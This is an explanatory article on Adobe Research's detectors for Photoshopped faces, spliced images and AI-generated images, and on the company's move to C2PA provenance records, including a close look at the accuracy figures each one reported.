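# Adobe Research on detecting manipulated images, and Adobe's turn to provenance

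## Detecting Photoshop edits, 2018 to 2019

Image forensics uses an image's pixels or file to determine whether and how somebody altered it, or whether software generated it. People commonly alter photographs with Adobe's software, including Photoshop, and the company's research arm, Adobe Research, has built detectors, which are trained classifiers that score an image as altered or untouched. From late 2019, Adobe put its main effort into provenance instead, meaning a recorded origin and editing history for a piece of media. The detectors of 2018 and 2019 came before that change, and their results are part of the evidence on whether it was sensible.

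Image forgery detection is older than deep learning. *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection*, by the computer scientist Hany Farid, described the field as a response to doctored photographs in tabloids, scientific journals, political campaigns and courtrooms. Each early tool looked for one particular trace of editing. 6abc, an American news outlet, described one that searched for duplicated patches and another that looked for breaks in the regular pattern in which a camera's sensor records red, green and blue. Farid said, "If we don't find traces of tampering, we don't say it's real."

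The Click's *Adobe Tackles Photo Forgeries* (2007), a repost of a Wired story, reported that after Reuters published a doctored war photograph, Adobe planned to release photo-authentication plug-ins for Photoshop as early as 2008. Dave Story, a vice president at Adobe, said that the company's values required it to build tools that detect tampering as well as tools that create it. Adobe also subsidised Farid's research. Its product manager Kevin Connor told 6abc that it was unhealthy for people to become too sceptical of what they saw, a reasonable worry for Adobe because "photoshop" had become a verb for faking pictures. Connor also pointed out that a forger who owns the detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes.

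Much of the money for the later work came from the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, through a programme called Media Forensics, or MediFor. When DARPA announced it, forensic analysts had few commercial tools and relied on their own experience, which made the job "more art than science", according to Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015). DARPA's *MediFor* page describes the aim as a single platform that would detect manipulations automatically, describe how they were made, and judge the overall integrity of an image or video. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, many separate algorithms each gave a file an integrity score, and fusion algorithms combined the scores into one so that analysts could start with the most suspicious files. The US standards institute, NIST, set and scored the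 tests, as Fiscus, Guan and colleagues explain in *2018 MediFor Challenge* (2019). Adobe's two best-known detectors of this period were both developed with MediFor funding.

### Three ways to score a detector

A detector gives each image a score and labels it "altered" if the score is above a chosen threshold. Accuracy is the share of individual images labeled correctly. Ranking metrics don't depend on a threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image. Average precision (AP) is higher when the fakes are near the top of a list ordered from most to least suspicious. In a forced-choice test, the task is to pick the altered image from a pair containing one real and one altered image, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

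A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose it labels an image as edited when the score is above 0.5, and it gives an original photograph 0.1 and its edited copy 0.3. It picks out the edited copy in a forced choice between the two, but passes that copy as genuine when judging it alone. The remedy is to calibrate the threshold for the kind of image being tested, which requires labelled examples of that kind. Someone looking at a suspicious photograph online usually has neither the original nor such examples.

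### The two-stream detector of 2018

*Learning Rich Features for Image Manipulation Detection* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2018) covers three old techniques: splicing (pasting in part of another photograph), copy-move (duplicating something within the same photograph) and removal (erasing an object and filling the hole). Three of the paper's four contributors were at the University of Maryland. The fourth, Vlad Morariu, had moved to Adobe Research by publication but did the work at Maryland, so the detector is only loosely connected to Adobe.

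The team retrained Faster R-CNN, a standard network for finding objects, to detect tampering. The network proposes rectangles that may contain something of interest, then classifies each one. The team's version has two streams. One processes the ordinary colour image and picks up unnatural edges or jumps in contrast. The other processes only noise. To extract the noise, a filter estimates each pixel's value from its neighbours and keeps the difference between the estimate and the real value, which leaves something like television static. The filters come from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in files, and the team found that three of the 30 basic filters did nearly as well as all 30. An object cut from another photograph tends to bring that photograph's noise with it, and the mismatch can remain even after an editor has smoothed the visible edge.

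The network then multiplies the two streams' features for each rectangle ($x = f_{RGB}^{T} f_N$, where $f_{RGB}$ holds the colour features and $f_N$ the noise features), which lets it learn from combinations of colour and noise evidence. It outputs a box around the suspect region. In a further experiment, the team also had it label the box as splicing, copy-move or removal.

Real forgeries were scarce, so the team first trained the detector on 42,000 automatically generated image pairs, made by pasting objects from one photograph into another, and then fine-tuned it on each benchmark. The main benchmark, NIST16, had 404 training images and 160 test images. On it, the detector reached a pixel-level AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.764 for the best earlier method with a published figure. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pixels that were altered with the share of altered pixels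 that were flagged, was 0.722, compared with 0.571. Copy-move was the hardest of the three techniques to detect because the duplicated patch comes from the same photograph and has much the same noise.

The F1 score uses the best threshold for each image separately, which is conventional in the field but impossible for a photograph whose true state is unknown. The benchmark also scored pixels, so it measured how well the network outlined an altered region; Zhou and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate for untouched photographs. In a June 2018 company post, *Spotting Image Manipulation with AI*, Adobe went further, saying that AI could pick out manipulated images in seconds where an expert had needed hours. Adobe also acknowledged in the post that the techniques still needed work and did not settle the "absolute truth" of a photo. Jon Brandt, a director at Adobe Research, said there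 that deciding which pictures to believe often comes down to trust and reputation, including a publisher's chain of custody for a photograph.

### Scripting Photoshop to catch warped faces

The second detector, more fully Adobe's own than the first, targeted edits made with Photoshop's Face-Aware Liquify tool. The tool has sliders that reshape facial features, for example by widening a smile, narrowing a nose or moving the eyes apart. It adds nothing from another photograph, so there is no foreign noise to find. According to Kunz (2020), in *Advancing the Science of Image Forensics*, the project began when Richard Zhang and Oliver Wang of Adobe Research wondered whether the tool left a signal, while looking at it for another purpose. They worked with Sheng-Yu Wang, Andrew Owens and Alexei Efros of UC Berkeley.

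In *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) solved the shortage of training data by writing a script that made Photoshop edit faces from Flickr and Open Images, a public research dataset. The script used Face-Aware Liquify, a tool that fits a mesh to the landmarks of a face and moves the mesh's points according to 16 parameters. It drew values for these parameters at random and edited each photograph six times. No artist would choose settings at random, but the researchers bet that random settings would cover the realistic ones along with many others.

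The paper gives three different counts for the resulting data. Its text lists 185,000 original and 1.1 million edited faces, its dataset table lists 157,000 and 942,000, and its training details list 135,400 and 812,400. The last pair is the right one for the classifier because it comes from the description of the training run. The team sampled each original six times as often as each edited face, so that the network trained on equal numbers of both.

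To test whether training on random edits would carry over to human ones, the team hired a professional artist to alter 50 photographs, half to make the person more attractive and half to change the expression. The artist made one set of 50 edits with Face-Aware Liquify and another with the general Liquify brush, which moves pixels freehand, and spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each image.

The team trained two networks on the scripted data. The first classifies whether a face has been warped. They trained it at two resolutions, with the shorter side of the image at 400 or 700 pixels. They also tried augmenting the training images by randomly recompressing, resizing and recolouring them, so that the network would not depend on pristine files.

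The second network predicts a flow field, which gives each pixel's horizontal and vertical shift between the original and the warped photograph. The script had kept every original, so the team could use existing software to estimate the true field $U$ for each pair, then train the network $\mathcal{F}$ to reproduce it from the warped image $X$ alone. The training used three losses, or penalties.

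The endpoint loss penalises the distance between the predicted and the true shift at each pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{epe} = \lVert M \odot (\mathcal{F}(X) - U) \rVert_2$$

Here $M$ is a mask that drops pixels where the estimate of the true shift is unreliable. The multiscale loss compares how the shift changes from place to place, horizontally and vertically, over steps $s$ of 2, 8, 32 and 64 pixels. It pushes the network towards smooth fields like those a real warp produces:

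$$\mathcal{L}_{ms} = \sum_{s}\sum_{t \in \{x,y\}} \lVert M \odot (\nabla_t^s \mathcal{F}(X) - \nabla_t^s U) \rVert_2$$

The reconstruction loss runs the predicted warp backwards, an operation written $\mathcal{T}$, and penalises whatever difference remains from the original photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert \mathcal{T}(X; \mathcal{F}(X)) - X_{orig} \rVert_1$$

The total is a weighted sum, with weights of 1.5, 15 and 1:

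$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{epe} + 15\,\mathcal{L}_{ms} + 1\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

The reconstruction loss alone would not have been enough, because in a smooth patch of cheek many different shifts give nearly the same picture, and the loss barely distinguishes the right one from the others. But in the paper's first version, adding it to the other two losses nearly doubled how much of a random warp the network could undo.

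### What the face detector could do

The first version of the paper came out in June 2019, along with Adobe's announcement, and the final version followed in September with a different classifier network and better figures. For the human comparison, 40 people recruited online each judged 35 pairs of faces after 15 practice pairs. They saw an original and an edited face side by side for six seconds and had to pick the edited one.

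| Test | Random edits | Artist's edits |
|---|---|---|
| People, forced choice | 53.5% | 71.1% |
| First version, forced choice | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| First version, average precision | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| First version, accuracy | 93.9% | 84.0% |
| Final version, high resolution, accuracy | 97.1% | 90.0% |

The three middle rows describe the same classifier, which is the source of the famous "99 percent". Adobe Research's *Image Forensics* (2019) described the test with pairs of images, gave the human result as 53 percent, and said that the network had achieved results "as high as 99 percent". The network's forced-choice result is the one comparable to the human 53 percent. The press presented the 99 percent as a general detection rate. Engadget (2019) wrote that the network detected altered images up to 99 percent of the time, and Popular Science's *Adobe is teaching artificial intelligence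 to sniff out Photoshopped images* gave it "roughly 99 percent accuracy". On single images, the classifier's accuracy was 93.9%, and 84.0% on the artist's work.

Even the 93.9% figure overstates how reliable the detector would be in everyday use, because half of the test images were edited. If only one face in a hundred were edited, the first version's classifier would catch about 94 of the 100 edited faces in a set of 10,000 photographs. At its measured error rate, it would also flag about 610 of the 9,900 originals, so roughly seven in eight of its flags would be wrong.

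People did better on the artist's edits than on the random ones, since the artist's changes were easier to see. The detector did worse, and its lead over them in forced choice shrank from 46 points to 21. Its accuracy also fell much further than its average precision, which points to a calibration problem. The network still scored most of the edited faces above the originals, but the threshold that suited the random edits no longer suited the artist's. Wang and colleagues suggested that resetting the threshold would recover part of the loss. The final version's 90.0% is a good result for a network that had never trained on human edits, though it rests on 100 images and one artist.

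Undoing the warp went less well. On the artist's Face-Aware Liquify edits, the final network brought the picture closer to the original by 2.21 decibels on average, which corresponds to removing about 40% of the squared pixel error.

It is less clear which cues the network used. Efros credited a mixture of low-level traces, such as the artefacts that warping leaves in the pixels, and higher-level cues, such as the layout of the face. The team tried to separate the two by warping images of random noise. The detector trained on faces could still rank warped noise above unwarped noise, with an average precision of 92.9%, so it had learned some low-level traces. But a detector trained only on warped noise scored 49.6% on faces, no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues concluded that low-level cues are not enough. That conclusion may be slightly premature, because photographs contain compression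 patterns and textures that random noise lacks, and a network trained on noise would not have been trained on them. Zhang was more cautious, telling Kunz, "you don't know exactly how they solved the problem."

### Where it failed

Which cues a model relies on matters in practice because low-level traces are fragile. After Facebook had processed the images, the high-resolution model's accuracy fell to 55.0%, little better than chance. The low-resolution model trained with augmentation did somewhat better, at 67.0%. The high-resolution model may have owed its lead to fine detail, which is lost first when a platform shrinks and recompresses a picture. The model that did best in the laboratory was the worse choice for photographs found on Facebook, and much of the worry about doctored pictures concerns social media.

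Printing and scanning did similar damage, lowering accuracy from 94.2% to 69.2% in a test meant to imitate checking a magazine cover. Heavy blurring reduced the first version's classifier to chance accuracy. When fxguide, a visual-effects site, asked about compressed files, Adobe's team replied that blurring and JPEG compression had degraded performance without making the detector useless, which is true for moderate blurring and compression.

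The detector was 64.0% accurate on the artist's freehand edits with the general Liquify brush. The brush seems similar to Face-Aware Liquify to a user, since both tools move pixels around, but it can also alter hair and body, which the scripted training edits never touched. In the first version, trying to undo the brush edits left the pictures slightly further from the originals than before. On its project page, the team calls this the "dataset bias" problem and names airbrushing as another retouch that can make detection very hard. Wang and colleagues thought that scripting a wider range of warps would probably help. It probably would for the warps included, but someone would have to add more for each new tool.

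The detector also could not replace its predecessor. Adobe's team told fxguide that the new detector was not designed to detect splicing and referred readers to the 2018 paper for that. A newsroom would have needed both detectors, others for edits that neither covered, and a way to combine their results, which is roughly what MediFor was trying to build.

### What the researchers claimed

The researchers were mostly more modest than the coverage, which by Kunz's account reached more than 100 million people. They claimed that their method was the first designed to detect facial warping, that it outperformed human viewers, and that it had some success in locating and reversing the edits. The evidence supports these claims for edits made with Face-Aware Liquify in reasonably clean files. In the abstract, they wrote that the system works on "real, artist-created image manipulations", but the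 evidence supports this only when the artist used Face-Aware Liquify. They called the method one tool in a larger toolbox and warned on their project page that detection is "by no means a solved problem". Zhang said that a universal undo button was "still far from reality".

Adobe did not present the detector as a product either. The Jakarta Post's *Adobe's new AI tool can detect facial manipulations using Photoshop* (2019) reported no sign that the company meant to sell it. The team spoke to fxguide after a stage demonstration that autumn. By then, Adobe had announced the Content Authenticity Initiative, its industry group for provenance, and the researchers themselves were saying that metadata and context were critical to detecting fake media.

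In the June announcement, Gavin Miller, then head of Adobe Research, called the work an important step towards detecting "certain types of image editing" and said that the undo function worked surprisingly well. But Miller said that, beyond such technology, "the best defense will be a sophisticated public", people who know that a picture may have been altered, often to delight them and sometimes to mislead them.

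## Why Adobe chose provenance, 2019 to 2023

Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) with The New York Times Company and Twitter in November 2019 to develop an industry standard for provenance, which Adobe then called attribution. In *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019), Adobe argued that a picture can mislead people who don't know who altered it or how, so creators need a way to identify themselves and disclose their changes. Adobe also promised to help teach the public to evaluate digital media. It did not mention detection there, although it had announced its detector of warped faces five months earlier.

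The post was short and mainly an invitation to partners, so the omission is weak evidence of what Adobe's managers thought of detectors. Still, the argument now usually given for the decision, that forgers would outpace detectors, appeared publicly only later, one part at a time.

In August 2020, Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues proposed a design for the standard in *The Content Authenticity Initiative*. They wrote that detection, education and attribution would have to work together. Detection could reduce the amount of deceptive media, they wrote, but they foresaw "an escalating arms race" in which detection techniques "will struggle to keep pace". They gave no figures for this forecast, but one of the eleven authors, Hany Farid, had spent years building detectors, and Adobe had subsidised his early forensic research. Andy Parsons, the initiative's director at Adobe, announced the white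 paper in *CAI Achieves Milestone*. He called detection work "important" and asked whether the public shouldn't also have a way to learn who made a picture and how it had changed.

In October, Parsons (2020) wrote in *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative*, slides for a conference on photo metadata, that detection leads to an arms race. Parsons added that the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest, had reached 65% accuracy, "well short of needs". That month Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, told Vanian (2020) in *How Adobe plans to fight the scourge of deepfakes* that the arms race showed no sign of slowing. Rao also worried that if manipulated images became common, people "will not believe the lies nor the truth".

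Rao said in a 2023 Wall Street Journal interview, which To Vima republished, that Adobe's first idea had been to build a deepfake detector. People would trust it only if it were about 99% accurate, he said, but "what we saw was more like 60%". He concluded that "detection is not the answer", and Adobe started the CAI to help people prove what was true.

### What a perfect detector would leave unsolved

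Adobe's spokespeople gave five reasons for provenance between 2019 and 2023, and it helps to ask how far each would still apply if a detector never made mistakes.

A detector that stayed perfect would end the arms race, because no amount of adjusting would get a fake past it. Attackers can target provenance too. Rosenthol and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious user could strip an image's record and sign it again as its originator, or photograph a screen to get a clean copy. But an attacker can't easily produce someone else's signature, which would require stealing a key or breaking the cryptography, whereas fooling a classifier may take only repeated attempts. This is an advantage for provenance, though it protects the signer's identity and doesn't guarantee that the picture is truthful.

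The worry about errors would also disappear, by definition.

Rao said in the 2023 interview that by the time somebody labels a lie, millions of people have already believed it: "You can't unring that bell." This problem applies to even an accurate detector if a fact-checker runs it after a picture has spread, but not to one that a platform runs on every upload before showing it to anyone. A provenance record informs viewers in time only if the platform displays it and they look at it.

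The loss of belief in true images is harder to assess. At a March 2023 event, transcribed in CSIS's *We Hold These Truths*, Rao called it "the real critical problem". Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that sells provenance technology, gave an example from an earlier career at the US State Department. Syrians had risked their lives to film the war, and bad-faith actors at the UN Security Council and elsewhere dismissed the footage as fake. The term "liar's dividend" refers to the benefit liars get from such doubt.

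A perfect detector could show that nobody had altered or generated the Syrian footage, provided that people trusted whoever ran it. But it would not catch a genuine photograph of one war with a caption naming another. A signed record can include the time, the place and the photographer, so this reason for provenance survives in a narrower form than Rao gave it. Considering the imperfect detectors that exist, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, that a digital signature on the original file is "the only trustable protection" against claims that it is fake. They work at Microsoft, which helped found the provenance standard, but their reasoning is sound. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can make a near copy with an image generator and let a detector correctly report that the copy is synthetic.

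The fifth reason was that artists wanted credit for their work, which a detector of manipulated images could not give them. Allen wrote in *Adobe Reinforces Commitment to Content Authenticity* in 2020 that artists on Behance, Adobe's portfolio site, constantly asked for credit when their work spread online without their names. Many of these artists are also Adobe's customers, which raises the question of motive. In an interview for Futurum Group's *Generative AI Spurs Adobe's Investment In Digital Content Transparency*, published in early 2024, an analyst suggested to Parsons that companies in general were acting less from ethics than to manage the risks of their own AI. "I would like to think it's both," Parsons replied, adding that creators and Adobe's customers had a lot at stake. Futurum disclosed that it does business with firms named in the article.

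### Whether 99 percent would be enough

Rao's accuracy argument can be tested with the same arithmetic as the face detector's false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives a million images, of which 10,000 (1%) are fake, and runs a detector that is equally accurate on fake and real images.

| Detector's accuracy | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
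|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 65% | 6,500 | 346,500 | 1.8% |

The weaker detector is useless for this job. The stronger one meets Rao's standard, but half the images it flags are real. For 90% of its flags to be correct while it caught the same number of fakes, it could wrongly flag only 1,100 of the 990,000 real images, or about 0.1%.

The contest's organisers at Facebook had made the same point. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, warned that false alarms from even an extremely accurate model would outnumber its correct detections, because fakes might make up less than one in a million real-world videos. They proposed a weighted precision, which estimates from a test set how many flags would be correct in ordinary traffic:

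$$wP = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\, FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of fakes caught, $FP$ is the number of real videos wrongly flagged, and $\alpha$ is the ratio of real to fake videos in ordinary traffic divided by the same ratio in the test. If half the test videos and 1% of the videos in ordinary traffic are fake, $\alpha$ is 99, and the formula gives the percentages in the table.

All of this assumes that someone is screening everything. Flags are more reliable when a picture editor checks only images that already look suspicious. If half of those are fake, 99% of the stronger detector's flags will be correct, and 65% of the weaker one's. An editor can also raise the threshold, which makes flags more accurate but misses more fakes. In a test on internet videos, about half of them fake, 98% of the flags from the contest's winning model were correct when it was set to catch a tenth of the fakes, and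 54% when it was set to catch nine-tenths. The accuracy argument is therefore strong against automatic public labels, but much weaker against experts using detectors as one piece of evidence.

### The 65 percent figure

Entrants in the Deepfake Detection Challenge trained models to recognise video clips in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. The organisers then tested the models on 10,000 ten-second clips that no entrant had seen, half of them fake. Half of the clips came from the internet, and the other half came from the organisers' own recordings of paid actors who did not appear in the training data.

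In *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), Meta reported that the winner, Selim Seferbekov, achieved "an accuracy of 65.18 percent" on the hidden clips. Parsons was therefore repeating the organiser's own wording. But in *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020), Meta called the same number average precision, a ranking score. Dolhansky and colleagues did not give the figure in their paper's results. They ranked the entries by log loss:

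$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of clips and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer for clip $i$. A lower log loss is better, and a model that answers "50%" every time scores 0.693. Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and $e^{-0.42798}$ is 0.6518, which is unlikely to match the famous 65% by coincidence. The 65% is probably the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the winning model gave to the correct answer, not the share of clips it got right. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 65.18% on every clip would have the same log loss, even though it would label every clip correctly at a threshold of 50%.

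This figure isn't comparable to the 93.9% or 84.0% that Adobe's first face-warping detector scored on single photographs. The contest used a different medium, a different manipulation and probably a different measure. It also included material from outside the entrants' training data, whereas Adobe's best results came from edits made with the same Photoshop tool that had produced its training images.

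The source of Rao's 60% is even harder to identify, because he named no test, medium or measure. By his account, Adobe saw the figure before it started the CAI. But the contest opened in December 2019, a month after the CAI's launch, and its results came out in June 2020. Either Rao simplified the order of events or his figure came from somewhere else.

Even so, the contest supports part of Parsons's point. Seferbekov's model had a log loss of 0.198 on the organisers' own clips and 0.661 on the internet clips, hardly better than answering "50%" every time. Adobe's face detector had shown a similar weakness on edits and file processing that were not in its training data. But a single contest can't show an arms race, because that is a claim about change over time. Evidence for one would have to show whether detectors catch up after each new kind of fake, and how quickly.

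Meta also drew a different lesson from the result, suggesting that context and provenance might be the way to improve detection models, as additional signals.

### How a signed record works

Rosenthol and colleagues designed the alternative around a few standard cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short code that software computes from data. If anyone changes the data, the code no longer matches it.

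When a photojournalist takes a picture with a suitable camera, the camera writes a set of assertions, each a small labelled record of one thing, such as the time, the place or the camera's settings. Assertions can also record edits, the identity of the person responsible, thumbnails of earlier versions and the other images used in a composite. A person, a device or a program can make assertions.

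The camera then hashes each assertion and puts the hashes in a claim, along with a hash of the image. It then hashes the claim and signs that hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against the matching certificate, which identifies the key's owner.

When a picture editor later crops the photograph in Photoshop, the program writes new assertions and a new claim, which refers back to the camera's claim. The news organisation's publishing system can add another. In symbols, the claim at step $n$ and its signature are roughly

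$$C_n = \{H(a_1), \ldots, H(a_k),\; H(I_n),\; \mathrm{ref}(C_{n-1})\}, \qquad \sigma_n = \mathrm{Sign}_K(H(C_n))$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the new assertions, $I_n$ is the image as it now stands, $\mathrm{ref}(C_{n-1})$ points to the previous claim, and $K$ is the signer's private key. Changing a pixel, an assertion or an earlier step without signing again leaves a mismatch that software can find. The design does allow one kind of deletion. A later editor may remove an assertion, such as the name of someone who filmed an abuse, but the record shows that something of that type is missing.

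A valid signature means little if anyone can sign under any name, so the last part is a list of trusted certificates or of the authorities that issue them. The signer is usually the camera maker, software maker or publisher, signing on a user's behalf, which lets the user stay anonymous. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which took over the technical standard in 2021, kept this approach. C2PA (2025) compares its certificates to those that secure websites. In *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021), Adobe called the 2020 white paper "foundational".

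Software can verify all of this without assessing whether the picture is truthful. Rosenthol and colleagues wanted the standard to establish whether the record belongs to the image and is free of tampering. A valid record, they wrote, "does not imply anything about the trustworthiness" of the content. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene just as it signs any other. In *Just the facts*, Rao saw this limit as a virtue, since neither technology companies nor governments should be "arbiters of truth", and people would see the facts and decide for themselves.

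Somebody has to decide whose signatures count, and Rosenthol and colleagues did not cover the governance of the trust list in their paper. The World Privacy Forum has since pointed out that certified authorities make this decision in the C2PA system, and that people can come to distrust an image merely because it has no record. Rao encouraged that distrust, telling the CSIS audience that if a message from the president had no authenticity symbol, "you shouldn't believe it". This advice is reasonable only once honest publishers routinely sign their pictures and platforms keep the records attached, and neither was true in 2023.

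### The argument meets image generators

Adobe made its choice before text-to-image generators were in wide use. In *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024), Adobe acknowledged that generative AI "as we know it today didn't exist" in 2019. Its spokespeople then had retouched photographs and doctored videos in mind. In his 2020 slides, Parsons explained the initiative's timing with a 2019 video of the politician Nancy Pelosi that somebody had altered by simple means to make her seem drunk. Detection was hardly the obstacle in that case, since Facebook had refused to take the video down.

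By spring 2023 the worry was images generated entirely by AI. In *How Adobe plans to help you spot a deepfake*, Rao told Barrett (2023) that such images, including false ones of Donald Trump's arrest made with the generator Midjourney, still contained clues such as wrong shadows and extra fingers, but he expected these to disappear. He called the race to stop people from misusing the tools "frankly, insoluble" and thought it better to help honest people prove their honesty. The U.S. Department of Defense repeated the forecast in its January 2025 guidance on Content Credentials, the signed records that follow the C2PA standard, warning that traditional verification methods "may struggle to keep up". Like the 2020 version, this was a prediction rather than a measurement, and it needs checking against how well detectors of AI-generated images later performed.

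The generators also created a second use for provenance, which was labelling synthetic images. Adobe had originally argued for provenance as a way to prove that a real photograph was real. It released its own generator, Firefly, in March 2023. In Partnership on AI's *How Adobe designed its Firefly generative AI model with transparency and disclosure* (2024), the company explained that every Firefly image would have a Content Credential identifying it as AI-made. Such labelling works only when the generator's maker cooperates, and a propagandist can choose a generator that doesn't label its images. Adobe also conceded that if labelled deepfakes became widespread, liars might find it easier to dismiss real pictures, and it answered that everyone should adopt Content Credentials.

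### "Not the answer"

Rosenthol and colleagues held that detection alone is insufficient, while Rao told the Wall Street Journal that "detection is not the answer". These claims lead to different decisions, though people often treat them as the same. The first implies that a company should build provenance and keep improving its detectors, and the second that money spent on detectors is largely wasted.

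The false-alarm calculations, detectors' poor results on unfamiliar material and their inability to supply a photograph's history are good evidence for the first claim, but not for the second. Rao may not have meant the second claim literally, because in the same interview he said it was "great to continue to research this area". In slides from February 2024, the Content Authenticity Initiative still listed detection as one of four pillars, along with policy, education and provenance, though it described provenance as proving what is real "as opposed to detecting what is false".

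At the CSIS event, Matt Turek of DARPA, which had helped fund Adobe's detectors, instead described provenance as "another layer" in addition to detection. He said a forger would have to fool every detector his programmes combined, sometimes tens of them. Turek did not expect the layers to stop a determined state, but he thought they could put convincing forgery out of reach of a person working alone.

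Young and colleagues treated detectors as a last resort for media that signing, watermarking and fingerprinting had missed, but called detection the main line of defence against people who misuse open-source or custom-built generators. Such people have no reason to sign what they make, and a provenance check can show only that their images have no record, which is also true of most genuine photographs.

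## Adobe's detectors for AI-generated images, 2019 to 2026

Adobe's researchers ran two of the experiments on whether detectors fall behind new kinds of fake images. The earlier paper, *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), came out in December 2019, a month after Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative. It showed that a detector trained on images from a single generator could recognise images from many others. The same five researchers, from Adobe Research and two universities, had built the face-warping detector.

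The image generators of the time were based on convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Many were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones. A CNN generator builds a picture by repeatedly enlarging and filtering a coarse grid, which can leave faint regular patterns. If different generators leave similar patterns, a detector may work regardless of which one made an image.

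### Training on one generator

The team used 20 versions of one GAN, ProGAN, each of which produced one kind of subject, such as cats or buses. They generated 360,000 fakes, added 360,000 real photographs of the same subjects, and trained a standard image classifier to separate the two. They then tested it on images from ProGAN and ten other generators, including five more GANs, a program that sharpens low-resolution photographs and another that swaps faces.

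As with the face-warping detector, the team altered some of the training images at random, this time with blur and JPEG compression, to prepare the detector for processed pictures. This also helped it detect unprocessed images from unfamiliar generators, presumably because blur and compression destroy ProGAN's finest traces and make the network rely more on cues that other generators share. The table gives results for five of the generators. Its last three columns describe a version trained on images that each had a 10% chance of being blurred and a 10% chance of being compressed.

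| Test generator | Average precision, no blur or JPEG in training | Average precision, with blur and JPEG | Accuracy, original threshold | Accuracy, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3% | 99.6% | 87.1% | 96.8% |
| BigGAN | 72.2% | 84.5% | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| GauGAN | 67.0% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 85.5% |
| SAN (sharpening) | 93.6% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 68.0% |
| DeepFake (face swaps) | 98.2% | 89.0% | 53.5% | 80.7% |

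The detector improved greatly on some generators but got worse on others, so the average over all eleven rose only from 90.1% to 92.6%. SAN adds only fine detail, which blurring removes.

The last two columns show the calibration problem again. Across the ten unfamiliar generators, accuracy averaged 78.0% at the threshold learned in training and 87.5% at the best threshold for each generator, which can be found only by knowing which images are fake. When the team let the detector adjust using one real and one fake image from each new generator, the average rose only to 80.5%.

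Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt the detector from scratch and confirmed that varied training images and simulated processing help it generalise. Their results for three of the eleven test sets, including SAN and face swaps, differed between runs, so the exact figures in those two rows of the table deserve little weight.

Wang and colleagues did not expect their success to last, as their title suggests. In practice, a GAN's generator never fully defeats the discriminator it is trained against, and they warned that if this changed, synthetic images could suddenly become indistinguishable from real ones. They also worried about social media. On 2,000 faces from a public website, half of them made by StyleGAN, the detector's accuracy was 83.6%, and it fell to 74.9% when they resized the pictures. On faces warped in Photoshop,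 the detector did no better than chance. A forger usually wants only one picture, so someone who can generate many may pick one that passes the detector.

### Adding generators in order of release

Diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, soon displaced GANs. The 2019 detector performed poorly on diffusion images. *DetectZoo* (2026) re-ran published detectors on GenImage, a large collection made mostly with diffusion models. In one comparison, the 2019 detector's accuracy was 51.7%, while several newer ones reached 95% to 99%.

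A company that maintained a detector would presumably retrain it as new generators appeared. *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023), by Epstein, Jain and colleagues, all at Adobe, simulated this with 570,221 images from 14 generators dating from June 2020 to March 2023, and about 225,000 ordinary images from LAION-400M, a collection drawn from the web. The researchers trained a detector on the ordinary images and those from the oldest generator, then tested it on all 14 generators. They added the remaining generators to the training set one at a time, from oldest to newest, keeping all the earlier images and retesting the detector after each addition. The results show how a detector from each date would have handled generators that did not yet exist.

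Once the detector had been trained on a generator's images, its AUC for that generator was about 100% and it caught at least 96% of the generated images. Epstein and colleagues reported that accuracy on real images typically stayed near 100%. Training on new generators did not make the detector lose its ability to detect images from earlier ones.

The detector was often excellent at ranking fakes above real images, even with generators missing from its training data, but the share of fakes it caught was much less dependable. When the team tested each version of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion just before adding it to the training data, the AUC was 98% or higher.

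GLIDE, a model that OpenAI released in December 2021, is the clearest case. A detector trained on images from the two generators that preceded it had a perfect AUC on GLIDE but caught only 15% of its images. The GLIDE images scored higher than the real ones, but most fell below the threshold for being flagged. A lower threshold would have caught them, but choosing it would have required some images already known to come from GLIDE. The detector would therefore have been very useful for sorting a large batch of images by suspicion, but unreliable for judging a single GLIDE image.

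The detector also did poorly on images from Adobe's own generator, Firefly, even after training on images from the other 13. Epstein and colleagues took this as a sign that Firefly differed significantly from earlier models. Training on Firefly images solved the problem, but a detector's maker must first obtain such images.

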